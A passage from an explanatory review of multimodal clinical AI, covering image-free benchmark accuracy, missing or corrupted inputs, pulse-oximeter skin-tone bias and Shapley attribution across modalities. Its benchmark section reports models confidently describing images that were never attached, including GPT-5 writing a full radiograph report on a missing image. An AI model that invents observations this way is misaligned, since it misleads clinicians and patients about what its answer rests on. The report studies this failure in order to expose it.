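| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | Asadi and colleagues |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | Asadi and colleagues |
| Six sources | Open models | 62.6% | 54.0% | Wang and colleagues |
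| Six sources | GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 61.6% | Wang and colleagues |

A high score without the image is not always a fault in the model. Many JAMA questions describe the patient's symptoms and test results at length, and clinicians who assessed the questions judged that most could be answered from the text. But GPT-5 also scored almost twice the 20% expected from guessing on the 175 questions in the third row, which clinicians had chosen because the text did not reveal the answer. It may have memorised some of the questions or learned which diagnoses quiz writers favour.

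GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on those 175 questions because it usually declined to answer without the image. A hospital would want it to decline, but refusals count as wrong answers in the accuracy score.

The default answer also matters in yes-or-no tests. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the radiographs with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B usually declined to answer, and every answer from the other two vision-language models in the "uses image" group was no. The accuracy of those two models then depended only on how often the correct answer was no. Swapping in another radiograph avoids this problem because the model still receives the kind of image the question refers to.

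The wording of the options can also help models guess the answer. Given only the answer options, the open models scored 29.7%, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. In many questions, the correct option was the longest. Wang and colleagues lengthened wrong options in 306 such questions without changing the correct one, and average accuracy across 17 model configurations fell by 6.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

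Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer using this kind of clue without seeing the image. They trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

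Unlike the model, the radiologists had no chance to study 100,000 questions by the same writers, so the comparison did not test medical skill. The result shows that patterns in the ReXVQA questions are enough for a top score, but not that the lower-scoring vision-language models ignored the radiographs.

The same paper shows that models may not mention that an image is missing. When asked 200 questions about images that were not attached, the leading models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a missing chest radiograph and reported no abnormality. A fluent written rationale is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

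### Can better questions isolate image use?

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. For MedXpertQA-MM, this left 514 of the 2,000 questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.8% to 52.3%.

These lower scores do not measure the models' true visual ability, because the procedure keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image. This removes lucky guesses and easy cases, and keeps cases where the text is misleading. The remaining questions are useful for ranking the models that took part in the filtering, as Asadi and colleagues recommend.

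Wang and colleagues combined filtering with rewriting to produce a set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM. Accuracy from text alone was 5.2%, well below chance, which again indicates strong selection. Accuracy was 26.6% with the image, question and options, and 28.5% with only the image and options, so adding the question text slightly lowered accuracy on average.

To see why, the team examined 300 wrong answers from three models. Another AI model classified 32 of them (11%) as cases where the question text had overridden decisive evidence in the image. Three medical reviewers checked 100 of the 300 answers and agreed with its classification on 92. In a separate sample of 70 errors, the most common cause was a problem with the question or its data (29 cases), followed by faulty reasoning (21) and misreading the image (15). Text dominance therefore causes some of the errors on these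 questions but is not the main cause.

### Which generations of models do these results cover?

The five studies appeared between September 2025 and September 2026, but some of the models they tested are considerably older. Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and older systems. Restrepo and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and open models of at most 11 billion parameters. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the newest commercial model evaluated in any of the five studies. They used the later GPT-5.6 Sol only to prepare and judge test material.

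Newer models seem to gain more from images. On MedXpertQA-MM, the image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 17 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and test, but that is not true of their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro on this test. Part of Gemini 3 Pro's larger gain could come from its declining to answer more often when the image was missing.

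A model that uses images well in exam questions may still ignore them when a patient's record suggests a different answer. Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points from the images in MedXpertQA-MM, but in Restrepo and colleagues' test it gained nothing from the radiographs and followed the contradictory text almost every time. None of the other four studies set a patient's record against the image, and the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may not hold for later models. A hospital considering a newer model would need to repeat the text swap on it, using the kinds of notes it would receive in practice.

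## What happens when an input is missing, corrupted or out of date?

In the swap tests, researchers deliberately gave models the wrong image or text. In a hospital this can happen by accident, and then nobody knows which input is wrong. Suppose a 58-year-old woman is short of breath, and a fused model estimates her risk of respiratory failure from a chest radiograph, her notes and her vital signs.

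### Five ways an input can fail

A patient's radiograph may be missing because a network link is down. Late fusion by averaging can leave it out, and so can MedFuse, but most early and joint fusion models expect a fixed number of inputs and need a substitute for it. Software can easily detect a missing file and display a warning. Without that warning, a clinician who sees a probability of 30% can't tell whether it is based on three inputs or two.

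A degraded input, such as a blurred radiograph, is harder to detect than a missing one because the encoder still produces a vector of the usual length. In early fusion, the later layers treat that vector like any other. A joint fusion model could learn to give blurred images less weight, but only if the training data include enough of them. In late fusion, the image score keeps its fixed weight, but staff could notice that it differs from the other scores.

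An input may also be out of date. If doctors drained fluid from around the woman's lung this morning and her newest radiograph is from yesterday, a model using any of the three kinds of fusion will still factor in the drained fluid. The image is sharp and belongs to her, so only its timestamp shows that it is out of date. The Michigan respiratory failure model computes the same features from a heart rate measured five minutes ago as from the same rate measured hours ago.

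If a clerk files a radiograph under the wrong patient's name, the model combines evidence about two people. Early and joint fusion give a single probability with no sign of the mix-up. Late fusion may show two conflicting scores, but scores can also conflict when both inputs belong to the same patient. Yao, Yin and colleagues point out in *DrFuse* (2024) that a patient with meningitis can have a high risk of death and a clear chest radiograph. A better check might compare the patient's record with traits that software can infer from the image, such as age and sex, but this would miss mix-ups between patients with similar traits.

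Finally, a sensor may be less accurate for some groups of patients. A pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen, might read 93% when the true value is 87%. Because 93% is a plausible reading, all three kinds of fusion process it as normal, and the error is not visible in the output.

### Placeholders, masks and modality dropout

The simplest way to handle a missing input is to substitute a placeholder, often a vector of zeros, but the network processes the zeros as if they were data. Suppose the matching scores in an attention layer are 2 for the vital signs and 1 for the notes. A zero vector in place of the radiograph gets a score of 0, and softmax turns the three scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention mask replaces that score of 0 with minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of exactly 0, and the other weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

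A mask keeps the placeholder for a missing radiograph out of the calculation, but the network must still learn to predict without the image. Modality dropout teaches it to do this by removing a randomly chosen modality from some patients' data during training, which also discourages the network from relying on a single modality.

*Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness* (Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda, 2026) combined masks with dropout in a joint fusion model. The task was to predict 14 labels from 62,071 MIMIC radiographs, each with ten clinical features such as age, vital signs and the presenting complaint. In one experiment, the researchers trained on complete data and then removed one modality from a growing share of the test patients. The table compares variants of the same architecture by AUROC, with more weight on common labels.

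| Method | Complete data | Clinical data missing for half | Clinical data missing for all | Radiograph missing for half | Radiograph missing for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks and dropout | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.738 | 0.718 |
| Zeros as placeholder | 0.823 | 0.681 | 0.558 | 0.723 | 0.694 |
| Switching between models | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.740 | 0.723 |
| Early fusion | 0.819 | 0.794 | 0.789 | 0.722 | 0.718 |
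| Late fusion | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.784 | 0.743 | 0.723 |

The model's AUROC fell almost to chance when zeros replaced the clinical data, although every patient still had a radiograph and an image-only model scored 0.784. The zeros had ruined the model's use of the radiographs, which were the stronger modality.

Masks and dropout worked much better. Given only the radiograph, this model even beat the image-only model (0.801 versus 0.784), probably because training with clinical data had improved its image encoder. The paper states that the method outperforms its competitors at every level of missingness, but its results include exceptions. For example, switching to a separate clinical model was slightly better when every radiograph was missing.

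Late fusion had a lower AUROC when half the patients lacked clinical data (0.722) than when all of them lacked it (0.784). Caruso and colleagues attribute this to weak predictions for rare labels. Another likely cause is that AUROC ranks all patients together, although half the scores were averages across models and half came from the image model alone. If the two kinds of score are on different scales, a single alarm threshold will not suit both groups.

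In a second experiment, the team removed a modality from up to 75% of the training patients and tested on complete data. Removing 75% of the radiographs lowered the AUROC of the model with masks and dropout only from 0.826 to 0.806. Missing data therefore did less harm in training than in use. The team did not test the model with data missing at both stages, as would happen in a hospital with incomplete records, and did not report calibration.

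When preparing the data, the team also treated values outside a set range as missing, because some recorded temperatures were several thousand degrees. The range for oxygen saturation went up to 120%, although the true maximum is 100%. Where possible, they replaced vital signs from arrival with ones measured closer to the time of the radiograph. This reduces the use of outdated values, but the rule as described does not exclude measurements taken after the radiograph, and these would not exist yet in live use.

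### Reconstructing the missing input

Another defence is to estimate the missing input from the others. Yao and colleagues consider it infeasible to generate a radiograph from EHR data, because the record does not describe the patient's anatomy in enough detail. DrFuse instead splits the information in each modality into a part shared with the other modality and a part found only in that one. If the radiograph is missing, the model takes the shared part from the EHR data and masks the part unique to the image.

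Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring of Critical Care*, reconstruct a vector sequence instead of the raw data. Their model predicts death in hospital from notes, vital signs and laboratory values recorded in the first 48 hours of intensive care. For a patient who has only notes, it works as follows:

1. An encoder converts the notes into a sequence of vectors along a 48-hour timeline.
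2. Learned vectors called generative prompts act as queries in cross-attention over the notes. The result stands in for the missing measurements.
3. The model adds one marker to the real sequence and another to the generated one, so that later layers can treat them differently.
4. Further prompts identify which modality is missing and adjust how the model summarises the timeline.

On MIMIC-IV, the method's AUPRC was 0.520 from measurements alone, compared with 0.515 for the best competing model, and 0.451 from notes alone, compared with 0.438. With both inputs present, it scored 0.559, below the 0.577 of the model it was built on, so the robustness came with somewhat worse performance on complete records. The team also trained and selected the model for the specific missing input it would face, whereas a hospital may not know in advance which input will fail.

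A test on the older MIMIC-III data measured the effect of each step separately. With notes alone, the AUPRC was 0.538 without prompts and 0.585 with all of them. Adding only the generative prompts, which fill the gap, raised it to 0.557, and so did adding only the markers, which indicate what is missing.

A reconstruction contains no new measurement of the patient. It can help the network interpret the notes, but it cannot show a fall in blood pressure that nobody recorded. In one published case, the model wrongly predicted death from the notes until prompts were added. The prompts reversed the prediction, and the reconstructed measurements lowered the predicted risk most. The new prediction was correct, but a clinician would need to know that the change came largely from values that were never measured. The study did not report calibration.

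### Weighting inputs by estimated reliability

Masks and reconstruction deal with absent inputs, but a corrupted input is still present. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, tested the two problems separately. In their model, each encoder produces an estimate μ and a precision τ, which is 1 divided by the variance. A small additional network produces a reliability weight r between 0 and 1. For one number in the vector, the fused estimate is

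μ_fused = Σ rτμ / (1 + Σ rτ)

and the fused variance is 1 / (1 + Σ rτ). The sums cover only the inputs that are present, and the 1 represents a neutral starting estimate of zero. In an invented example, the radiograph gives an estimate of 2 with a precision of 3 and a weight of 1. The laboratory results give −1 with a precision of 2.

| Laboratory results | Fused estimate | Fused variance |
|---|---|---|
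| Full weight (r = 1) | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Low weight (r = 0.1) | 1.38 | 0.24 |
| Missing | 1.50 | 0.25 |

As the weight on the laboratory results falls, the fused estimate approaches what it would be without them, and its variance rises. But the final layers calculate the probability from the estimate alone, so a clinician would not see the extra uncertainty unless the software displayed it separately.

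Palo and colleagues compared the model with several others on two MIMIC tasks. The first was to detect an enlarged heart from a radiograph, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and laboratory values, and the second was to predict death within 48 hours from structured data, time series, radiographs and text. The other models included Flex-MoE, which sends different combinations of inputs through different parts of its network. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over all incomplete combinations and over three levels of artificial corruption.

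| Task | Method | Complete | Missing inputs | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Reliability weighting | 0.758 | 0.701 | 0.759 |
| Enlarged heart | Flex-MoE | 0.757 | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| Death | Reliability weighting | 0.869 | 0.798 | 0.856 |
| Death | Flex-MoE | 0.869 | 0.783 | 0.859 |

Reliability weighting had its clearest advantage in the death-prediction task when inputs were missing. Even there, Flex-MoE had a higher AUPRC than reliability weighting (0.170 versus 0.161), an important measure because fewer than 3% of the cases were deaths. Much of the robustness came from training with missing inputs. On validation data for the death-prediction task, this training raised the AUROC with missing inputs from 0.786 to 0.812. In a separate comparison, adding the weights raised it from 0.810 to 0.825. Some of the ready-made features in this task may include information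 from after the moment of prediction.

The weights did not reliably indicate corruption. When the team replaced the laboratory values with random numbers, their average weight fell from 0.37 to 0.11, as it should. But the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.769, so the model had learned to discount values that were not improving its predictions anyway.

For the ECG, the weight fell from 0.45 to 0.36 under moderate noise, then rose to 0.51 under severe noise. The encoder's certainty also rose, so the noisy ECG's effective precision (rτ) was nearly twice that of a clean one. The AUROC fell to 0.745. Training had included no corrupted examples and had rewarded only correct predictions. Because predictions depend on the product of r and τ, training did not require r itself to measure quality.

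Palo and colleagues report Brier scores but warn against reading them as measures of calibration, because weighting the two outcomes unequally in training distorted the probabilities. With complete inputs, the scores were 0.218 for an enlarged heart and 0.074 for death. Giving every test patient the average risk would have scored better on both tasks, at about 0.186 and 0.027. The model's outputs would need recalibration before anyone could use them as risks. None of the three 2026 studies shows whether probabilities remain accurate when an input is missing.

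### Why random deletion can mislead

In all these experiments, researchers chose which inputs to remove. In a hospital, an input is often missing because a clinician judged it unnecessary. For example, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, doctors order radiographs for the 400 they are worried about. Of those 400, 120 (30%) have pneumonia, compared with 12 (2%) of the other 600.

| Why there is no radiograph | Share with pneumonia |
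|---|---|
| The doctor did not order one | 2% |
| The doctor ordered one, but the system lost it | 30% |
| A researcher deleted it at random from patients who had one | 30% |

A model trained on hospital records in which radiographs are missing because doctors saw no need for them will treat a missing radiograph as a sign of low risk. If the image server fails, the model will underestimate the risk of the patients doctors were most worried about. A model trained only on records with radiographs deleted at random will instead overestimate the risk of patients who never needed one.

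Randomly deleting radiographs is a fair test of how a model handles a server failure, but it provides little evidence about patients whose clinicians did not order a radiograph, because every patient in the test had one to delete. This limitation applies to Caruso and colleagues' data and to CareBench's stepwise removal of radiographs. Caruso and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not represent why data are missing.

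Yao and colleagues note that many patients who need a radiograph cannot have one for clinical or administrative reasons. A missing image can therefore also indicate very high risk, for example when a patient is too unstable to move. Software could record whether an examination was never ordered, is still pending or has failed, and developers could then test the model on each group separately.

### Does fusion correct a biased oximeter or hide its error?

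A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and estimates oxygen saturation from how much the blood absorbs. Melanin in the skin also absorbs light, especially red. According to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (2023), early work found that a reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, but the same assurance required 95% in Black patients.

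The problem drew wide attention after a 2020 University of Michigan study compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, measured skin tone directly instead of using race. It tested five models of fingertip oximeter on 903 intensive care patients in England, with 11,018 paired measurements. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

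This small shift had large effects near a decision threshold. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in, depending on the device, 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. The standard measure of overall accuracy did not show this difference. These were cheap devices for home use, so the figures may not apply to hospital monitors.

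Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' pulse oximeter readings would not solve the problem. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, analysed 218,000 pairs of measurements from US intensive care units. They found that readings were higher on average and more variable for Black patients. An alarm threshold of 88.5% detected 30% of low-oxygen cases in White patients and 22% in Black patients. Raising the threshold to 90.5% for Black patients brought detection to 29%, but false alarms rose to 4.0%, compared with 2.5% for White patients.

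Fusion could do better if another input carried independent information about oxygen. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) suggests that breathing signals might. Oxygen estimates based on these signals differed less between Black and White people than the oximeter readings did. But the study compared the estimates with the oximeter, not with arterial blood. Estimates that stayed close to the average for everyone would also differ less between the groups, even if they were no more accurate.

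The label also has to be independent of the oximeter. A model trained to predict low oxygen in arterial blood can learn to give less weight to a normal oximeter reading when the patient is breathing fast. If the label is a later oximeter reading, or a diagnosis based partly on one, training rewards the model for reproducing the oximeter's error.

A falsely normal reading can also affect the other inputs. A doctor who sees an oxygen saturation of 94% may not order a blood test or a radiograph, so the model receives no evidence against the reading. If the model has learned to associate missing tests with low risk, the error lowers its risk estimate twice, through the reading and through the missing tests. Weighting inputs by reliability is unlikely to help, because the reading looks normal.

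No study described here used arterial blood as the reference to compare a fused model's errors across skin tones, so it is unknown whether fusion reduces the bias in practice. Fusion can, however, make the bias harder to notice. A nurse can question an oxygen saturation of 94% on a monitor, but cannot tell from a combined risk of 20% how much of it depends on the oximeter.

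## How can a prediction be divided among its modalities?

An attribution divides a prediction numerically among its inputs. It could show a nurse that most of a combined risk came from the oximeter, so she could question the reading. Researchers also divide a model's accuracy among its modalities to find which ones matter across many patients. The two divisions can give different results, and both depend on what the researcher puts in place of a missing modality.

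### Removing or shuffling one modality

The simplest method is modality ablation, which means removing or masking one modality and measuring what changes. If V is the model's accuracy or AUROC and M is the full set of modalities, the contribution of modality m is

ablation(m) = V(M) − V(M without m)

Using one patient's predicted probability as V gives the contribution to that patient's prediction.

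The result depends on what replaces the missing modality. In Caruso and colleagues' test, replacing missing clinical data with zeros did more damage than the loss of the data itself. *SHAPE* (2022), which divides accuracy among modalities, nevertheless replaces an absent modality with zeros.

Permutation avoids placeholders by giving each patient another patient's data for one modality. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned this into a measure of how much a model relies on a modality:

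score(m) = (accuracy with all inputs − average accuracy with m shuffled) / Z

They propose two values for Z. One is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which helps compare different tasks. The other is the model's own accuracy, which helps compare models on the same task. Suppose a model is 80% accurate, shuffling the images lowers this to 70%, and always giving the most common answer would be 60% accurate. The score is the drop in accuracy divided by Z, which is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 with the first value and 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 with the second.

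Gat and colleagues found that, when answering questions about everyday images, newer and more accurate models tended to rely less on the image than older ones. Higher accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model uses images better.

Shuffling one modality among patients can pair an 80-year-old's blood tests with a 20-year-old's chest radiograph. The training data contain no such combination, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the mismatch rather than from losing that modality's information.

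### The Shapley value

Ablation understates a modality's contribution when modalities overlap. The Michigan respiratory failure model had an AUROC of 0.82 with both modalities, 0.78 with the image alone and 0.77 with the EHR data alone. By ablation, the image contributes 0.05 and the EHR data 0.04. These add up to 0.09, but the combined model is 0.32 above chance. Either modality could provide the other 0.23, so removing only one leaves it intact.

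The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the whole gain. The modalities join the model one at a time, and each gets credit for the improvement when it joins. Averaging the credit over every possible order gives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of modalities, and v(S) is the AUROC with the modalities in set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out modality i, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. With two modalities there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

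image: ½(0.78 − 0.50) + ½(0.82 − 0.77) = 0.165

EHR: ½(0.77 − 0.50) + ½(0.82 − 0.78) = 0.155

The two values add up to 0.32, as they always must. Each is the modality's ablation figure plus half of the 0.23 that the two modalities share. A model trained on the EHR data alone scores only 0.05 less than one trained on both, so someone who reads that the image contributes 0.165 might overestimate the loss if the X-ray machine broke down.

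The three AUROCs also come from three separately trained models, so the shares describe how useful each kind of data is for this task, not how much the combined model relies on the radiograph.

### Equal shares can hide an interaction

A hypothetical program checks whether a doctor has put a chest drain on the correct side. A radiograph taken beforehand shows which lung has collapsed, and the note records the side of the drain. Collapses are equally common on the left and right, and mistakes are equally likely on both sides. Neither the radiograph nor the note alone helps find mistakes, but together they identify every one.

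The table compares this program with one in which each modality is sufficient by itself. The first three columns of figures are AUROCs.

| Case | Image alone | Note alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Loss if either is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is sufficient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The two programs have identical Shapley values, but without images the first works normally and the second is useless. Ablation distinguishes the two cases. In the second, however, the ablation figures add up to 1.00, twice the actual gain over chance, because ablation credits each modality with the entire joint gain.

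### Separating interaction from addition

A model is additive if its score is the sum of one part that depends only on the text t and another that depends only on the image v:

f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

Late fusion by weighted average has this form. In an interactive model, the effect of the image depends on the text, as when a shadow on the lung counts for more in a patient with a fever. A network that can learn interactions may not have done so, and Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test for this called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection). It replaces each of the model's scores with the closest additive approximation:

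EMAP(tᵢ, vᵢ) = mean of f(tᵢ, v) over all images + mean of f(t, vᵢ) over all texts − mean of f over all pairs

If accuracy stays the same, the model was not using interactions to improve its predictions. Suppose the chest drain program gives a score of +4 when the sides differ and −4 when they match. For a note that records a drain on the left, half of the radiographs give +4 and half give −4, so the mean is 0. The other two means are also 0. Every patient then has the same score, so the program can no longer find any mistakes.

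Hessel and Lee confirmed this on artificial data that required an interaction, where EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. EMAP barely reduced performance on six of the seven tasks they then tried, which were based on social media posts with images and text.

One of the six tasks was to classify the sentiment of tweets. The best interactive model was 80.9% accurate, its EMAP version 80.7%, and a simple additive model 76.1%. Nearly all of the interactive model's advantage over the additive model therefore came from better use of the text and the image separately, rather than from interactions between them.

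EMAP needs a prediction for every possible pairing of inputs from the two modalities, or a million predictions for 1,000 patients. For a large dataset, repeated samples of about 500 can be used instead. The result describes only one model on one dataset, so a real interaction may exist that the model had too few examples to learn. For a fused clinical model, EMAP would check a common reason for preferring joint fusion to late fusion, which is that one modality changes the meaning of another.

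Partial information decomposition measures interaction in the data instead. It divides the information that two modalities provide about the label, measured in bits, into four parts:

total = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Redundancy, R, is information that both modalities contain. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each, and synergy, S, is information available only from the two together. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition that considers every way of re-pairing the two modalities while keeping each one's relationship with the label. Synergy is the difference between the information in the real pairs and the information in the least informative re-pairing. If half of the drains were on the wrong side, the chest drain example would have one bit of synergy and no redundant or unique information.

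These quantities explain why the Shapley values in the table are equal. The first modality alone provides R + U₁ bits, and adding it to the second provides another U₁ + S. If v measures information instead of AUROC, the Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ₁ = U₁ + ½(R + S)

Redundancy and synergy enter the formula in the same way, so the result cannot distinguish them.

In a MIMIC dataset with two inputs, Liang and colleagues estimated that 0.17 of the 0.23 bits of predictive information were unique to one input and only 0.01 bits were synergy, meaning information available only when the inputs are combined. This agrees with earlier results in which single-modality models did nearly as well as fused ones. For prognosis in 209 patients with pancreatic cancer, synergy was the largest part (0.15 bits), followed by information unique to gene data (0.08) and to tissue images (0.06).

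The sizes of these estimates are unreliable. On artificial data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, one of the team's two methods found only 0.14 bits of synergy, along with 0.07 bits of redundancy where there was none. It correctly identified synergy as the largest part but missed most of it. The decomposition also gives one result for a whole dataset, though *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) proposes a way to estimate interactions for individual cases.

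### Shares of a single prediction

Clinicians need to know what affected the prediction for the patient in front of them. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for individual inputs, gives every word, image patch or laboratory value a positive or negative number. MM-SHAP combines these numbers into a share for each modality:

share of m = (sum of |φⱼ| over the features in m) / (sum of |φⱼ| over all features)

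*Cross-attention enables deep learning on limited omics-imaging-clinical data* uses such sums to compare images, gene activity and clinical variables in a lung cancer model. *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* first divides each modality's sum by its number of features, so that a modality does not get a larger share just because it has more features.

Whether SHAP values are summed or averaged can reverse the ranking of the modalities. Suppose an image has 100 patches with an absolute SHAP value of 0.01 each, and a record has ten variables with 0.05 each. The image's share is 67% if the values are summed (1.0 against 0.5) but 17% if they are averaged (0.01 against 0.05). The prediction is the same in both cases, so a percentage means little unless the software also shows how it was calculated.

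Absolute values also discard the direction of each contribution. If one laboratory result raises the predicted risk and another lowers it by the same amount, they cancel out in the prediction, but both increase the share attributed to laboratory results. *Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models* (2024) keeps the signs of the contributions. It divides the prediction among groups of inputs, such as hip images, chest images and preoperative data, and then divides the preoperative part among its variables.

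*What are you looking at?*, a study of medical models, distinguishes measures that depend on performance from those that do not. MM-SHAP does not use the correct answers, so a modality that pushes many predictions in the wrong direction can have a large share. Measuring the change in accuracy when that modality is removed would give it a negative contribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) uses data on Alzheimer's disease to argue that Shapley values averaged over patients cannot show which modality matters for a particular patient, because this varies with demographic and genetic factors.

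### What Shapley analysis found in clinical models

The largest analysis of this kind is HAIM (Holistic AI in Medicine), which Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*. It used MIMIC data from 6,485 patients, with 11 data sources in four modalities (demographic tables, time series, text and images). In this early-fusion design, fixed encoders turned each source into a vector, and a method based on decision trees made the prediction from the joined vectors.

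The team trained a separate model for every combination of sources. Eleven sources have 2,047 combinations, so the team trained 2,047 models to predict death within 48 hours and another 2,047 to predict discharge within 48 hours. For the ten chest diagnoses, it left out the radiology reports because software had extracted the labels from them. The remaining ten sources have 1,023 combinations, so each diagnosis required 1,023 models, bringing the total to 14,324.

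Images contributed most to the chest diagnoses, and time series contributed most to predicting death and discharge. The result for chest diagnoses is unsurprising, since the labels record what radiologists wrote about the same images. All four modalities had positive Shapley values on every task, but each additional modality brought a smaller gain, probably because their information overlaps.

HAIM's multimodal models had AUROCs 6% to 33% higher than the average single-source model. That average includes weak sources, such as a table of six demographic variables, so the gain over the best single source would be smaller. Soenksen and colleagues defined a modality's value as the average over its sources, so adding a poor source can lower a modality's share. If some of HAIM's features come from after the moment of prediction, as Palo and colleagues warn, they count toward the Shapley value of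 whichever modality contains them.

Wang, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Multimodal Risk Prediction with Physiological Signals, Medical Images and Clinical Notes*, similarly analysed about 11,600 MIMIC hospital stays. They combined EHR data, radiographs and radiology reports from the first 48 hours, using early, joint and late fusion. EHR data contributed the largest share to predictions of death and of stays over seven days, and radiographs never contributed the largest share. They concluded that all the modalities were helpful.

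The shares depend heavily on the AUROC assumed for a model with no inputs. HAIM set it at 0.5, but Wang and colleagues set it at 0. They therefore divided up the whole AUROC, including the 0.5 that random guessing would achieve, and each of the three modalities received a third of that 0.5. The table shows the published shares approximately recalculated from a baseline of 0.5, using the late fusion AUROCs of 0.823 for death and 0.736 for long stays.

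| Input | Death, published | Death, starting from 0.5 | Long stay, published | Long stay, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR data | 40% | 50% | 45% | 70% |
| Reports | 30% | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Radiographs | 30% | 25% | 22% | −2% |

For long stays, the radiographs' share of 22% disappears. This fits the other results. Radiographs alone had an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, and adding them to the other two inputs raised the AUROC only from 0.733 to 0.736, so the conclusion that every modality helps does not hold for this task.

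### A late-fusion model with exact shares

All these methods analyse a model after it has been built. An alternative is to design the model so that each contribution is visible. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, from November 2025, does this with late fusion. One network predicts death in hospital from vital signs and another predicts it from notes. The software converts both probabilities to log-odds and standardises them, so that 0 is the average patient. A logistic regression then combines the standardised scores z:

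log-odds of death = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

Each modality contributes c = wz, its weight times its score, and its share is |c| divided by the sum of both absolute contributions. If vital signs contribute +1.5 and notes −0.5, their shares are 75% and 25%. The formula is additive, so there is no interaction to divide and the order of the modalities does not matter. The division is exact for this final step, but not for the two networks that produce the scores.

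The shares show only relative size. Contributions of +0.03 and −0.01 also give 75% and 25%, although neither changes the prediction much. A clinician would need to see the contributions themselves, with their signs.

On 2,448 test patients, about 11% of whom died, the median share was 63% for vital signs and 37% for notes. For 394 patients (16%), one network predicted a risk above 50% and the other a risk below it. Of these patients, 28% died, compared with 4% of those for whom both networks predicted a low risk, so disagreement identifies a group worth a closer look. The notes network gave the higher risk in 360 of the 394 disagreements, probably in part because its uncorrected probabilities were too high.

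When a modality is missing, the system uses the remaining network with recalibrated probabilities. The last column shows the same network's AUPRC without recalibration.

| Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC without recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Vital signs only | 0.854 | 0.456 | 0.485 |
| Notes only | 0.873 | 0.473 | 0.526 |

Losing the vital signs lowers the AUPRC by 0.092, but more than half of that drop comes from the recalibration method, which gives many patients the same probability, so the model can no longer rank them against each other. But recalibration also made the notes network's probabilities much more accurate.

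Vital signs had the larger typical share of the prediction, but accuracy fell slightly more when the notes were missing. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. Even so, the modality that moves individual predictions most need not be the one that accuracy depends on most.

### A model with ten routes

Late fusion cannot represent interactions. Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, describe a joint fusion model that keeps them in separate, measurable routes. Its inputs are structured data, notes and chest radiographs from MIMIC. Each of the ten routes produces a vector:

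- Three routes carry one modality each.
- Six carry ordered pairs. In the route "image ← notes", the image representation draws on the notes through cross-attention, and "notes ← image" does the reverse.
- One combines all three modalities.

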